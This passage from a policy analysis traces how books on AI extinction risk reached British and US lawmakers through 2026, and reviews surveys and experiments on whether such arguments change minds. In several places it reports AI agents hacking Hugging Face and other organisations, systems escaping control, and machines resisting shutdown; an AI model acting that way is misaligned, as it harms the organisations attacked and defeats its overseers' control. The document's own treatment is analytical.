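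## Effects on lawmakers and governments

Lawmakers hear about far more problems than they have time to deal with. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain why they take up some and ignore others, drawing on 247 interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy. In his account, three conditions must hold at the same time. Officials must recognise a problem, often because of a disaster or a striking statistic. Specialists must have a proposal ready, which they may have developed for years while few others took an interest. The politics must be favourable, for instance after an election or a change in the public mood.

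Kingdon used the term "policy window" for the moment when a problem, a proposal and favorable political conditions come together. The window can close within weeks, so it mostly helps people who already have a proposal ready. A book can describe a problem and put forward a proposal, but it hardly ever creates the political conditions. It may take years to have any effect, and by then a more recent event will look like the cause.

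Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, a 1962 book about pesticides, has a much better documented path to government action than any book on AI. *The New Yorker* began printing it in instalments that June. In August a reporter asked President Kennedy whether the government would look into the long-term effects of DDT, and he answered that it already was, particularly since Carson's book. The following May, his science advisers reported that people had generally been unaware of how toxic pesticides were until the book was published. The government didn't ban most uses of DDT until 1972, after years of further research and lawsuits, so the evidence that Carson prompted the inquiry is stronger than the evidence that she caused the ban.

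### Testimony in the British Parliament

Most of the British evidence about *Superintelligence* comes from the University of Oxford's submission to the 2021 research assessment. In its case study, Oxford claims that Bostrom and other researchers at his Future of Humanity Institute informed the recommendations of three groups of parliamentarians.

| Group | Evidence from | What the group recommended | How close this is to the book |
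|---|---|---|---|
| House of Commons Science and Technology Committee | Owen Cotton-Barratt, March 2016 | A standing commission on AI, to set principles and advise on any regulation needed to limit its progress | Fairly close |
| House of Lords Select Committee on AI | Bostrom, October 2017, and written evidence from FHI | More funding for PhD places in AI | Not close |
| House of Lords Select Committee on AI | The same | Research funders should insist that applicants show awareness of possible misuse | Closer to FHI's separate work on malicious uses of AI |
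| All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI | Allan Dafoe, October 2017 | More attention to AI policy in other countries | Close only in a general way |

Only the commission sounds much like something a reader of *Superintelligence* would ask for, and the government never set it up. In November 2017 the government instead announced a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which had a related but broader advisory role.

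The call for more PhD places is odd to credit to Bostrom, since training more AI researchers would probably make AI advance faster. A more obvious source is a government-commissioned review of the British AI industry, which recommended at least 200 more places the same month he testified.

The third case is weak for other reasons. All-party groups are informal and have no official power. The one on AI quoted Dafoe as saying that AI is both a national and an international issue, a point many other people could have made. According to the case study's staff list, Dafoe didn't start his Oxford post until September 2018, almost a year later.

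The book may well have led the committees to invite these researchers, even if it didn't supply the recommendations. By 2017 Bostrom was probably the best-known writer on the dangers of superintelligence, so a committee that wanted a witness on the subject would naturally have thought of him. Cotton-Barratt worked at an institute that the book had made much more prominent. The book's role in the invitations is an inference, because the case study doesn't give the committees' reasons for them.

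### The 2023 AI Safety Summit

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. *The Precipice* and *The Coming Wave* were both out by then, but no minister or official appears to have said that either book prompted the summit.

Ord's ideas had reached Downing Street by September 2021, when Boris Johnson, then prime minister, quoted him by name in a speech to the UN General Assembly. Johnson compared humanity to a sixteen-year-old, and Ord makes a similar comparison with adolescence in *The Precipice*. But the speech was about climate change, which Ord considers a far smaller existential risk than AI, and Johnson left office more than a year before the summit.

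*The Coming Wave* came out in September 2023, three months after Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had announced the summit. Unless somebody in government had seen a draft, the book can't have led to the decision to hold it. Suleyman attended the summit as the head of an AI company, so officials didn't need his book to learn what he thought.

In June 2023 the British government appointed Ian Hogarth, an investor who had written notes on Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and recommended it to friends, to chair the taskforce that later became the AI Safety Institute. The appointment put someone who took Bostrom seriously in charge of public money and staff. But Hogarth had also invested in many AI companies and, two months earlier, had published a widely read essay in the *Financial Times* that called for a slower AI race. Either is a more obvious reason for the government to have chosen him than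 his interest in the book.

Other warnings came much closer in time to the decision to hold the summit. Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic two weeks before he announced it. Between the meeting and the announcement, all three executives signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

### What members of Congress have said about the 2025 book

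The evidence for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is more direct. Brad Sherman, a Democratic congressman from California, held up a copy in a hearing and recommended it. He said the title tells it all and complained that AI companies weren't really focused on the issue it raised.

Sherman knew about the issue before he came across the book. In a 2007 speech, seven years before *Superintelligence* came out, he called engineered intelligence potentially more explosive than the spread of nuclear weapons and described how intelligent computers could help to create still more intelligent ones. He also rejected the idea that a malevolent computer would be harmless as long as it stayed in its box, arguing that somebody would sell it hands in return for a good stock tip. Organisations that worked on AI risk mostly avoided political advocacy in those years, and some of their supporters learned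 of the speech only after he held up the book.

A book can still be useful to a politician who already agrees with it. Sherman could use it to show his colleagues in a few seconds that others shared his worry. At most, this is evidence that the book renewed Sherman's own attention to the issue.

MIRI reported in late 2025 that various members of Congress had said the book had a valuable impact on their thinking. MIRI didn't name the members or say what they now thought, and politicians also have reason to be polite to authors. MIRI wrote that it remained to be seen how much of this would turn into action.

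MIRI had also started to prepare the kind of proposal that Kingdon thought necessary. Its governance team published a draft treaty on the book's website when the book came out, and later a fuller draft of an international agreement. The team now wants to write detailed packages to hand directly to politicians. At about the same time, a committee of the Canadian House of Commons invited MIRI's chief executive to testify, and a MIRI researcher spoke to the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers. These invitations are easier to verify than private compliments, but they may have come more because of the team's technical work than because of the book.

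Zvi Mowshowitz says the book directly persuaded Congressman Greg Casar that AI is an existential risk. If he is right, this would be the book's most important known effect on a lawmaker. Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus and co-wrote a bill to ban superintelligence. But the claim is second-hand, and Casar's statement on the bill, quoted by Common Dreams, refers to experts' warnings and does not mention a book. A dated account from Casar of what he believed before he read the book would settle much of the question.

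### How Bernie Sanders came to propose a ban

In March 2026 the bill's other author, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, posted a video of his conversation in Berkeley with Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote the book. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, also took part.

According to yomoyomo, when Sanders asked about the worst case, Yudkowsky replied that AI would eventually become powerful enough not to need people, and would discard them. Sanders asked what that meant, and Yudkowsky told him to think of it as everyone dying. Kokotajlo compared it to habitat loss, noting that humans have driven many species to extinction without setting out to kill them. Soares rejected the hope that people would have the infrastructure to shut AI down safely by the time it became a threat.

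Sanders heard the book's argument from its authors, so he could have known it without reading the book. Neither he nor his staff appear to have said publicly that the book influenced him. The best available evidence of any influence is the order in which he adopted his positions and the reasons he gave for them.

| Date in 2026 | What Sanders did | Whom or what he pointed to |
|---|---|---|
| February | Called for Congress to slow AI down | Technology leaders he had just met |
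| March | Posted the Berkeley conversation | Yudkowsky, Soares and Kokotajlo |
| 29 April | Held a public panel at the Capitol | The 2023 statement on extinction, and four academics |
| 11 May | Called for progress towards a treaty to ban superintelligence | Scientists from the April panel |
| 10 August | Asked three AI companies to pause | AI systems that had escaped control, new viruses made with AI, and the companies' own promises |
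| 3 September | Announced a bill to ban superintelligence | The attack on Hugging Face, and company leaders' admissions |
| 23 September | Published the bill with Casar | The danger to humanity's future |

Sanders was already worried before the Berkeley video appeared. Gambino's *‘Slow this thing down’* reports a speech at Stanford in which Sanders said that Congress and the public had "not a clue" about the scale and speed of what was coming. He had just met people from the industry, whom he didn't name. Sanders sought out Yudkowsky and asked for the worst case, so he presumably had some idea of what he would hear, and the conversation may have been as much a result of his concern as a cause of it.

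Sanders also heard similar warnings elsewhere. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026) describes the April panel, where Max Tegmark told the audience to visit the Washington zoo and ask whether the smartest species was the one in the cages. This is the gorilla problem in a form that suits a politician. Tegmark had written *Life 3.0*, but he spoke in person as a scientist and campaigner, so his remark can't be credited to the book.

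When Sen. Bernie Sanders called for a treaty in May, he described superintelligence as "an artificial mind smarter than any human", capable of operating beyond human control (*Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, from his office). Walker (2026), in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, quotes the same words from Sanders's September announcement of the bill. He had therefore settled on the aim, and even the wording, two months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack may explain when he introduced the bill, but not why he wanted a ban.

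Yudkowsky and Soares may have persuaded him to go from slowing AI down to banning superintelligence, but the order of events is equally consistent with Tegmark having done so. Tegmark's Future of Life Institute had published a call to prohibit superintelligence in October 2025, a month after the book came out.

#### What the bill borrows

The contents of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act aren't good evidence that a particular book influenced it, because none of its ideas is found only in one book. The Act would ban superintelligence permanently, pause other advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and direct the United States to seek international agreements. Some violations could lead to 20 years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

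Yudkowsky and Soares share the bill's overall aim, but their best-known proposal is to restrict who can own powerful chips, which inspectors can count. The bill's central ban depends instead on what an AI system can do, which is much harder to establish.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as an AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers an AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This is a lower bar than the books set, because an AI that only matched people across many tasks would be closer to what companies call AGI. The definition therefore brings back the ambiguity that Yudkowsky and Soares avoided by dropping that term.

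Writing in the libertarian magazine Reason, Del Schlangen argues that the bill's full text goes further. It also bans any system with one of six "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence. These include the ability to automate or greatly speed up AI research and the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Sanders and Casar said in their press release that today's models can do both, so by their account the bill would outlaw AI that companies already use. Someone who thinks those systems are too dangerous might accept that, but it is a different policy from banning a machine that doesn't exist yet, and the bill's supporters would have to defend it as such.

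### What set off the alarm of September 2026?

Sanders was unusual in acting before September. Most of his colleagues reacted to events in a single week.

On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon posted that he had resigned from Anthropic after four months, giving up his equity. Solender (2026) says in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that this post "kicked off the frenzy". Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who still worked at Anthropic, supported him, and Marks wrote that human extinction could happen in the next few years. Within days, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats but also a handful of Republicans, were calling for urgent action.

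The attack on Hugging Face had become public in July, and two other companies had since admitted to similar incidents. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July that its systems had hacked three organisations, and an August case in which Meta's AI hacked another company during testing. These incidents prompted letters and investigations, but the broad alarm came only after Coxon spoke, so his resignation is the most likely trigger.

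Coxon's resignation was not enough by itself to get Congress's attention. Kokotajlo gave a similar warning when he left OpenAI in 2024, and also put his equity at risk, but Congress took little notice. By 2026 Coxon could point to AI systems that had broken into other organisations, his colleagues agreed with him in public, and the midterm elections were two months away. In Kingdon's terms, the incidents had made the problem hard to deny, and Coxon resigned when politicians had a reason to respond.

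The books may have prepared some lawmakers to believe Coxon, since a warning of extinction is less likely to sound absurd the second time someone hears it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had been out for almost a year by then. If the book alone had been enough to alarm Congress, the alarm should have come in the autumn of 2025, but the book could still have made the later reaction stronger.

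One remark suggests that this effect was small. In *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a *Wall Street Journal* report in Hindustan Times, the policy adviser Sam Silverman says that most politicians were hearing from a researcher for the first time. He can't have meant this literally, because researchers had testified to Congress for years. But if he is roughly right, the message of a bestseller by two AI researchers had not reached most politicians.

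Books may also have contributed through the people who gave the warnings. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, names the three experts whom Sanders invited to brief senators on 16 September: Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra. Cotra had helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack and had earlier worked at Open Philanthropy, which took up AI risk partly because of *Superintelligence*. A book that changes a donor's mind in 2014 can therefore help to bring an expert before senators in 2026, but so many other people and decisions were involved that nobody could say how much of the result is due to Bostrom's book.

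#### Many proposals for one problem

Lawmakers who wanted action on AI proposed very different measures. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, wanted every AI system to have a "kill switch" that a human could use. Senator Amy Klobuchar was working on a bill to make developers test their models with government experts, and Congressman Ro Khanna called for a new regulatory agency. Others asked for a special committee, partly to leave the work of learning about AI to someone else's staff. Common Dreams describes another bill, introduced on the day Sanders announced his, that would direct a federal agency to publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents.

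The kill switch shows that alarm about AI had spread much further than the books' arguments. Yudkowsky had told Sanders's staff why he expected a switch to fail, and much of Russell's work is about why a machine might resist being switched off. A legislator who accepted either argument would not expect a switch to solve the problem of superintelligence, though one could still be useful for weaker systems, such as the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

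AI companies had proposals ready too. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote that week that "the AI policy window is open, for now", and that the company intended to use it. "Policy window" is Kingdon's term. A warning about AI companies can open a window that benefits those same companies if they have more lobbyists and better-prepared drafts than their critics.

#### Doubters and opponents

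Not everyone in Congress found the warnings persuasive. A senior Democrat on one committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their credibility. Moderates in the argument about bluntness have long feared this reaction, but it came from one person, while dozens of colleagues said they were alarmed.

Opponents also questioned who was behind the campaign. Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, shared posts about whether Coxon had coordinated with nonprofits that warn about AI. Coxon said the decision to leave was his own. Cruz nevertheless called the technology "scary stuff" and hoped to make progress on Klobuchar's bill.

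Some critics had already blamed such warnings for violence. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that industry insiders, including Lehane, held "doomers" responsible after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. A blog in the name of the alleged attacker had discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Claims about harmful effects should meet the same standard of evidence as claims about good ones. The posts suggest that the alleged attacker knew of the book, but they don't show that he would have acted differently without it.

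### "Super intelligence" without the meaning

In September 2026 President Trump adopted the books' most important word, telling the UN General Assembly that his administration would encourage superintelligence rather than rein it in. He had also directed officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in government documents, because he thought "artificial" made it sound fake. Common Dreams inferred from his remarks that he didn't know "superintelligence" had a specific meaning.

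Many researchers have picked up the idea of instrumental convergence without learning the term. Trump, by contrast, has adopted the term "super intelligence" without the idea behind it, applying it to ordinary chatbots and software that sorts medical images. A count of the term in official documents would now show a huge increase, but it wouldn't measure how many officials had read Bostrom or worried about losing control of AI.

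The change also creates a problem for supporters of a ban. Sanders and Casar want to ban superintelligence but allow many kinds of AI. If the government uses one term for both, a voter could easily think they want to ban all AI. Their bill includes its own definition, but few voters will read it.

### From the elections to December

When the alarm began, the House had only four working days left before the November elections, and its Republican leaders showed little sign of urgency. Many Democrats spoke of AI as a task for 2027. The elections went well for them, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026).

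Casar had meanwhile started to favour a narrower bill. In an interview released on 11 November, he said that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI designs and builds better AI, might even win Republican support. Earlier that month he had posted "Ban RSI" online, a day after the research organisation METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company was using AI in its research. As Schlangen points out in Reason, the original bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it, so a narrower bill would need new drafting.

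Casar's new priority fits recent news better than it fits the book that supposedly persuaded him. A law that banned only self-improvement might not have stopped Sable, the AI in the book's extinction story, which can't improve itself much until after it takes over. This doesn't contradict Mowshowitz's claim, because a reader can accept a book's warning and then look for the measure most likely to pass.

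On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off the early training of its next model from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models and would wait 14 days before using a newly trained AI in research on later ones. Amodei also asked for mandatory testing and for legal measures to prevent recursive self-improvement. The delay to training was six weeks, and Amodei wrote that he still considered stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Common Dreams therefore exaggerated when it described the announcement as a halt to the development of Anthropic's most advanced models.

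Two days later, Sanders called AI a national emergency in a speech to the Senate. He again relied on warnings from the technology's creators, and said he would rather be safe than sorry. He also cited recent disruptions to air travel, banking and email, which he feared could be the start of much worse breakdowns. He argued for a ban on superintelligence without claiming that extinction was certain, so in this respect his case was closer to Ord's than to Yudkowsky and Soares's.

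Sanders planned to reintroduce his bill in January 2027, since unpassed bills lapse when a new Congress begins. Trump, who had promised to encourage superintelligence, would still be president and could veto the bill. Congress would then need two thirds of the votes in both chambers to make it law.

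## What surveys and experiments show about changed minds

No published study appears to have given a whole book on AI risk to randomly chosen people and later compared their opinions with those of similar people who hadn't received it. Researchers have instead tested a talk, some essays, single arguments and headlines. Their results give a rough idea of how much the books' arguments can change people's opinions, but they don't show how many readers finish a book or what those readers do a year later.

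### A talk and four essays

The closest test of one of the books took place at Harvard in March 2026. Soares summarised the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for about 13 minutes, then discussed it for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there and raised counterarguments. Audience questions took about another 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who filled in the same survey before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 didn't change it.

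The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject moved the most, by an average of 12 percentage points. None of the ten self-described experts moved up, and two moved down. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have gained more from the counterarguments, such as the possible benefit of training AI on human text, but two people are too few to support much of a conclusion.

These people had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, which helps explain why their median estimate was already around 50% beforehand. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. Respondents to the Harvard survey also had to assume that AI companies would carry on largely unimpeded, which probably raised their estimates. The survey had no comparison group. People answered right after listening to one of the book's authors, who also co-wrote the study, so the survey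 can't show how much of the rise remained a week later.

An older experiment had both a comparison group and a follow-up. In Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, Scott Alexander had about 3,000 readers each read one of five essays, assigned by the last digit of their birth date. Four were about AI risk, including Tim Urban's summary of Bostrom. The fifth, a control, was about whether we live in a simulation. Concern about AI risk rose by about half a point on a scale from 1 to 10, and about two thirds of the effect remained a month later. The four AI essays didn't differ significantly in their effect.

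Alexander also asked about separate steps in the argument. Before reading, people on average rated the likelihood that human-level AI would become superintelligent within a year at only 4.8 out of 10, and the likelihood that human-level AI would arrive before 2100 at 5.7. They gave 6.8 to the claim that a hostile superintelligence would defeat humanity. If other readers are similar, offering so little evidence that a machine would win weakens the books' case less than one might expect, and saying little about how fast AI would improve may weaken it more.

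Alexander's readers were unusual, though. Only about 2% had never heard of the debate about AI risk. One commenter suspected that some respondents were being polite to a writer they liked, and more than a third of those who took the first survey didn't return for the follow-up.

### Short arguments and counterarguments

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports on polls of about 570 members of the American public. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would lead to human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one short argument and then gave a new estimate. In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and the rest kept it the same. The average estimate rose by about 1.3%.

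An earlier and much smaller round had the opposite result. It listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only seven raised them. Merely mentioning an objection may therefore hurt an author's case more than leaving it out. But the participants saw no replies to the counterarguments. A book can include replies, as Russell's does, though nobody has tested whether that reverses the effect.

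One of the eleven arguments was a dummy, consisting only of the claim that AI might contribute a lot to music production, yet participants rated it the third most compelling. This strengthens the objection that the ratings Gates and Burns collected don't show changed minds.

The argument that experts are worried did worst at raising participants' estimates. A commenter pointed out that it gave 5% as an example of experts' estimates, which was lower than many participants' own figures, so some people may have moved towards it. Arguments about ordinary human activities getting out of hand did best, ahead of those that treat AI as a second intelligent species, as Russell's gorilla problem does. The writers describe the poll as small and scrappy, so this ranking is weak evidence.

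### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics of the books fear that warnings about extinction make people care less about biased software, misinformation and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read none. They then compared the groups' opinions.

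Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten, but this effect did not appear in the larger third experiment. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

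Hoes and Gilardi give good reason to doubt that frightening headlines make ordinary people stop caring about misinformation. Their results can't settle whether such headlines have that effect in a parliament or a foundation. Survey respondents can be very worried about two problems at once, but a committee that spends a day on superintelligence has less time for other issues.

### Jobs, children or extinction?

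Campaigners have asked what they should talk about if they want the public to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 people in the United States in October 2025, a month after *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out. They wrote 18 messages on six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk. Respondents saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling.

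Messages about jobs ranked first, those about children second, and those about existential risk last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons did moderately well and appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

This method ranks messages against each other but doesn't measure whether any of them changed an opinion. A message about extinction could come last and still make people more worried. A message can also rank high without leading people to act. People in the researchers' focus groups cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected them with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message can greatly lower the theme's average. This happened to mental health because of a message whose speaker found AI a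 good therapist until it made them doubt what was real.

Trippenbach and colleagues think the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book may fail because people defend themselves against reminders of death. They base this on psychological research into other subjects. The title's low ranking fits their explanation, but it could equally mean that respondents found extinction by AI implausible. They also discuss a counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that affected public opinion. They answer that viewers knew about Hiroshima and many remembered bombed cities, whereas nobody has experienced anything like an AI takeover.

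Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who reacted to a script as they listened. In July 2026 the script said people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August the researchers replaced the three executives with a real incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and participants no longer dismissed future dangers as scaremongering.

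Engagious calls the effect sizable but gives neither the scores nor the number of participants. The new script also included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction and dropped a weak argument about AI making people dumber, so the Hugging Face story may not explain the whole effect. Still, the result suggests that a true case can be more persuasive than a famous name, which gives authors a reason to prefer Christian's method to a page of blurbs.

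None of these tests settles the dispute between blunt and moderate authors. Settling it would require comparing the claim that everyone will die with the claim that there is, say, a one in five chance of that, in otherwise identical texts.

### Eighty hours of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has tested much longer exposure to arguments than a headline or a paragraph, which the books' defenders could say is too short to convince anyone. It first ran a tournament in 2022 for specialists and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that participants debated for four months with incentives to share their best arguments, yet neither group changed the other's views much. The median AI expert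 put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

Alexander later suggested that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments and had a dozen other questions to deal with. This objection applies less to a smaller project that the institute ran in April and May 2023, because its 22 participants concentrated on AI. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe recruiting eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people who were worried about AI. They asked the sceptics to read a long series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, which is probably the nearest any of these studies came to assigning a book. The two groups also debated online, held regular video calls and had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried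 participant spent 31.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after eight weeks | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
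| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Even these small changes may have had little to do with the debate. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, three of them because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. The sceptics' median estimate rose slightly, but their average fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

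The forecasts of existential catastrophe aren't comparable with Ord's one in ten because Rosenberg and colleagues counted only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. A future in which AI permanently ruled billions of people would not qualify. But this definition doesn't explain the gap between the groups, which remained large when the groups considered the deaths of 60% of humanity.

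The worried group and the sceptics understood each other's arguments fairly well and agreed that powerful AI was coming. They still disagreed about how soon it would far exceed people at everything, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The worried group reasoned from what humans had done to other large mammals, while the sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The sceptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, which most of these books rely on. They said real demonstrations, such as an AI that could copy itself and avoid shutdown, would persuade them more.

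The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* is a poor guide to how someone new to the subject would react. The researchers recruited the sceptics because they still put the chance of extinction below 1% after the earlier tournament, so they were bound to be hard to persuade. At Harvard, the newcomers changed their views most. A commenter under the study took the sceptics' resistance as strong evidence that the argument isn't good enough, reasoning that they had been right about so much else, but most evidence of forecasters' skill comes from questions that events settle within about two years.

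People may not need to raise their risk estimates much before they support action. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying justified the same policies as a 25% chance, because both were far too high.

### What polls can detect

Polls up to mid-2025 showed no clear rise in public concern about losing control of AI. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls from 2023 to June 2025 in which the share of people concerned stayed at around 60%, though other polls on AI gave a mixed picture. Most of those concerned didn't treat it as urgent. In a June 2025 survey of five countries, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, unemployment and several other problems. These polls came before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so they can serve only as a baseline for measuring the book's effect.

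Later polls have to match that baseline closely to show a change in opinion. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% of people agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A YouGov poll found 70% agreement with the same statement among American voters in July 2023, and a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates found about 40%. Someone comparing the 59% and the 70% could mistake a difference between pollsters for a change in public opinion.

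Even a perfect series of polls couldn't isolate the book's effect. Just before its publication in September 2025, news stories about AI and suicide pushed up online searches for "AI regulation", which had been close to zero until then. In the summer of 2026 people heard about several AI systems breaking into companies, and in September about Jacob Coxon's resignation, nine days before the British paperback was due. A rise in concern during either period could have come from any of these events. A rise could also take a while to appear, since most people in the July and August focus groups hadn't heard of the Hugging Face attack.

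The book's readership is also too small for a national poll to detect the effect of reading it. If 100,000 of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States read the book and all of them went from unworried to worried, the national figure would rise by about 0.04 percentage points. A typical poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, or some eight million adults. A poll could, however, pick up the effect of the interviews, headlines and arguments around the book.

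### From survey respondents to a senator

Hoes and Gilardi recruited their participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They read what the researchers give them and face no consequences for their answers. An investor or legislator chooses a book, spends hours reading it and may have to defend a change of mind to colleagues, donors or voters. The extra time lets the author answer more objections, which could make the effect larger. But people who choose the book may already agree with it, and a legislator may soon hear the opposite view from a lobbyist.

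More worry doesn't reliably lead to different policy views either. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes a study in which the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave people different forecasts of when transformative AI would arrive, from 2026 to 2060. Earlier dates made people slightly more worried about their jobs but didn't significantly change their views on government safety nets. Engagious found that its participants favoured measures such as safety tests and a kill switch whether or not they feared a catastrophe.

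Experiments that change only what one person reads also cannot reproduce the kind of influence Karnofsky described, since experts' reactions to *Superintelligence* influenced him most.

### A trial with free copies

A lottery for free books could show whether reading draws students into AI safety, and could also measure changes in opinion among general readers. The organisers would offer a free book about technology to anyone who agreed to answer two surveys, then draw lots to decide who got a book on AI risk and who got one on another subject. Six months later they would ask everyone how concerned they were about AI, how they ranked it among other problems, and whether they had donated money or written to a politician. Someone other than the author's employer should run the study, and questions about AI should be mixed with questions on other topics, so that people feel less pressure to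 give the answers they think the organisers want.

The number of people needed depends on how much answers vary and how small an effect the organisers want to detect. For the usual standard, an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level, the approximate formula is:

people per group = 16 × (standard deviation)² ÷ (difference between groups)²

Suppose concern on a ten-point scale has a standard deviation of 2.5, and the book raises it by half a point among its readers, as Alexander's essays did. If everyone read the book, each group would need 16 × 6.25 ÷ 0.25 = 400 people. If only half did, the average difference would shrink to a quarter of a point and each group would need 1,600. The organisers have to include people who never opened the book in the analysis, because those who finish it are likely to have been interested already. The last column of the table allows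 for a third of participants dropping out.

| Rise in concern among readers | Share who read the book | Average difference between groups | Needed in each group at the end | Total to recruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | All | 0.5 | 400 | 1,200 |
| 0.5 points | Half | 0.25 | 1,600 | 4,800 |
| 0.33 points | Half | 0.17 | 3,600 | 10,800 |
| 0.5 points | A quarter | 0.125 | 6,400 | 19,200 |

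A survey before the draw would reduce the number of participants needed. If people's answers before and after had a correlation of 0.7, the trial would need only about half as many (1 − 0.7² = 0.51). Doubling the share of people who finish the book, perhaps through reading groups, would cut the number to a quarter. At $20 a copy, 4,800 books would cost $96,000, or about 1.4% of what MIRI expected to spend in 2025.

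The same design would not work on Congress. With 535 members, each group would have about 267 people, and even if everyone answered, the trial could detect an average difference only if it were about 0.6 points or more on the 1-to-10 scale. If one member in ten read the book, those readers would have to move by about six points for the trial to detect the effect. Congressional staff are more numerous and easier to study. For members, a dated account of what one of them read and then did would be more informative than a trial.
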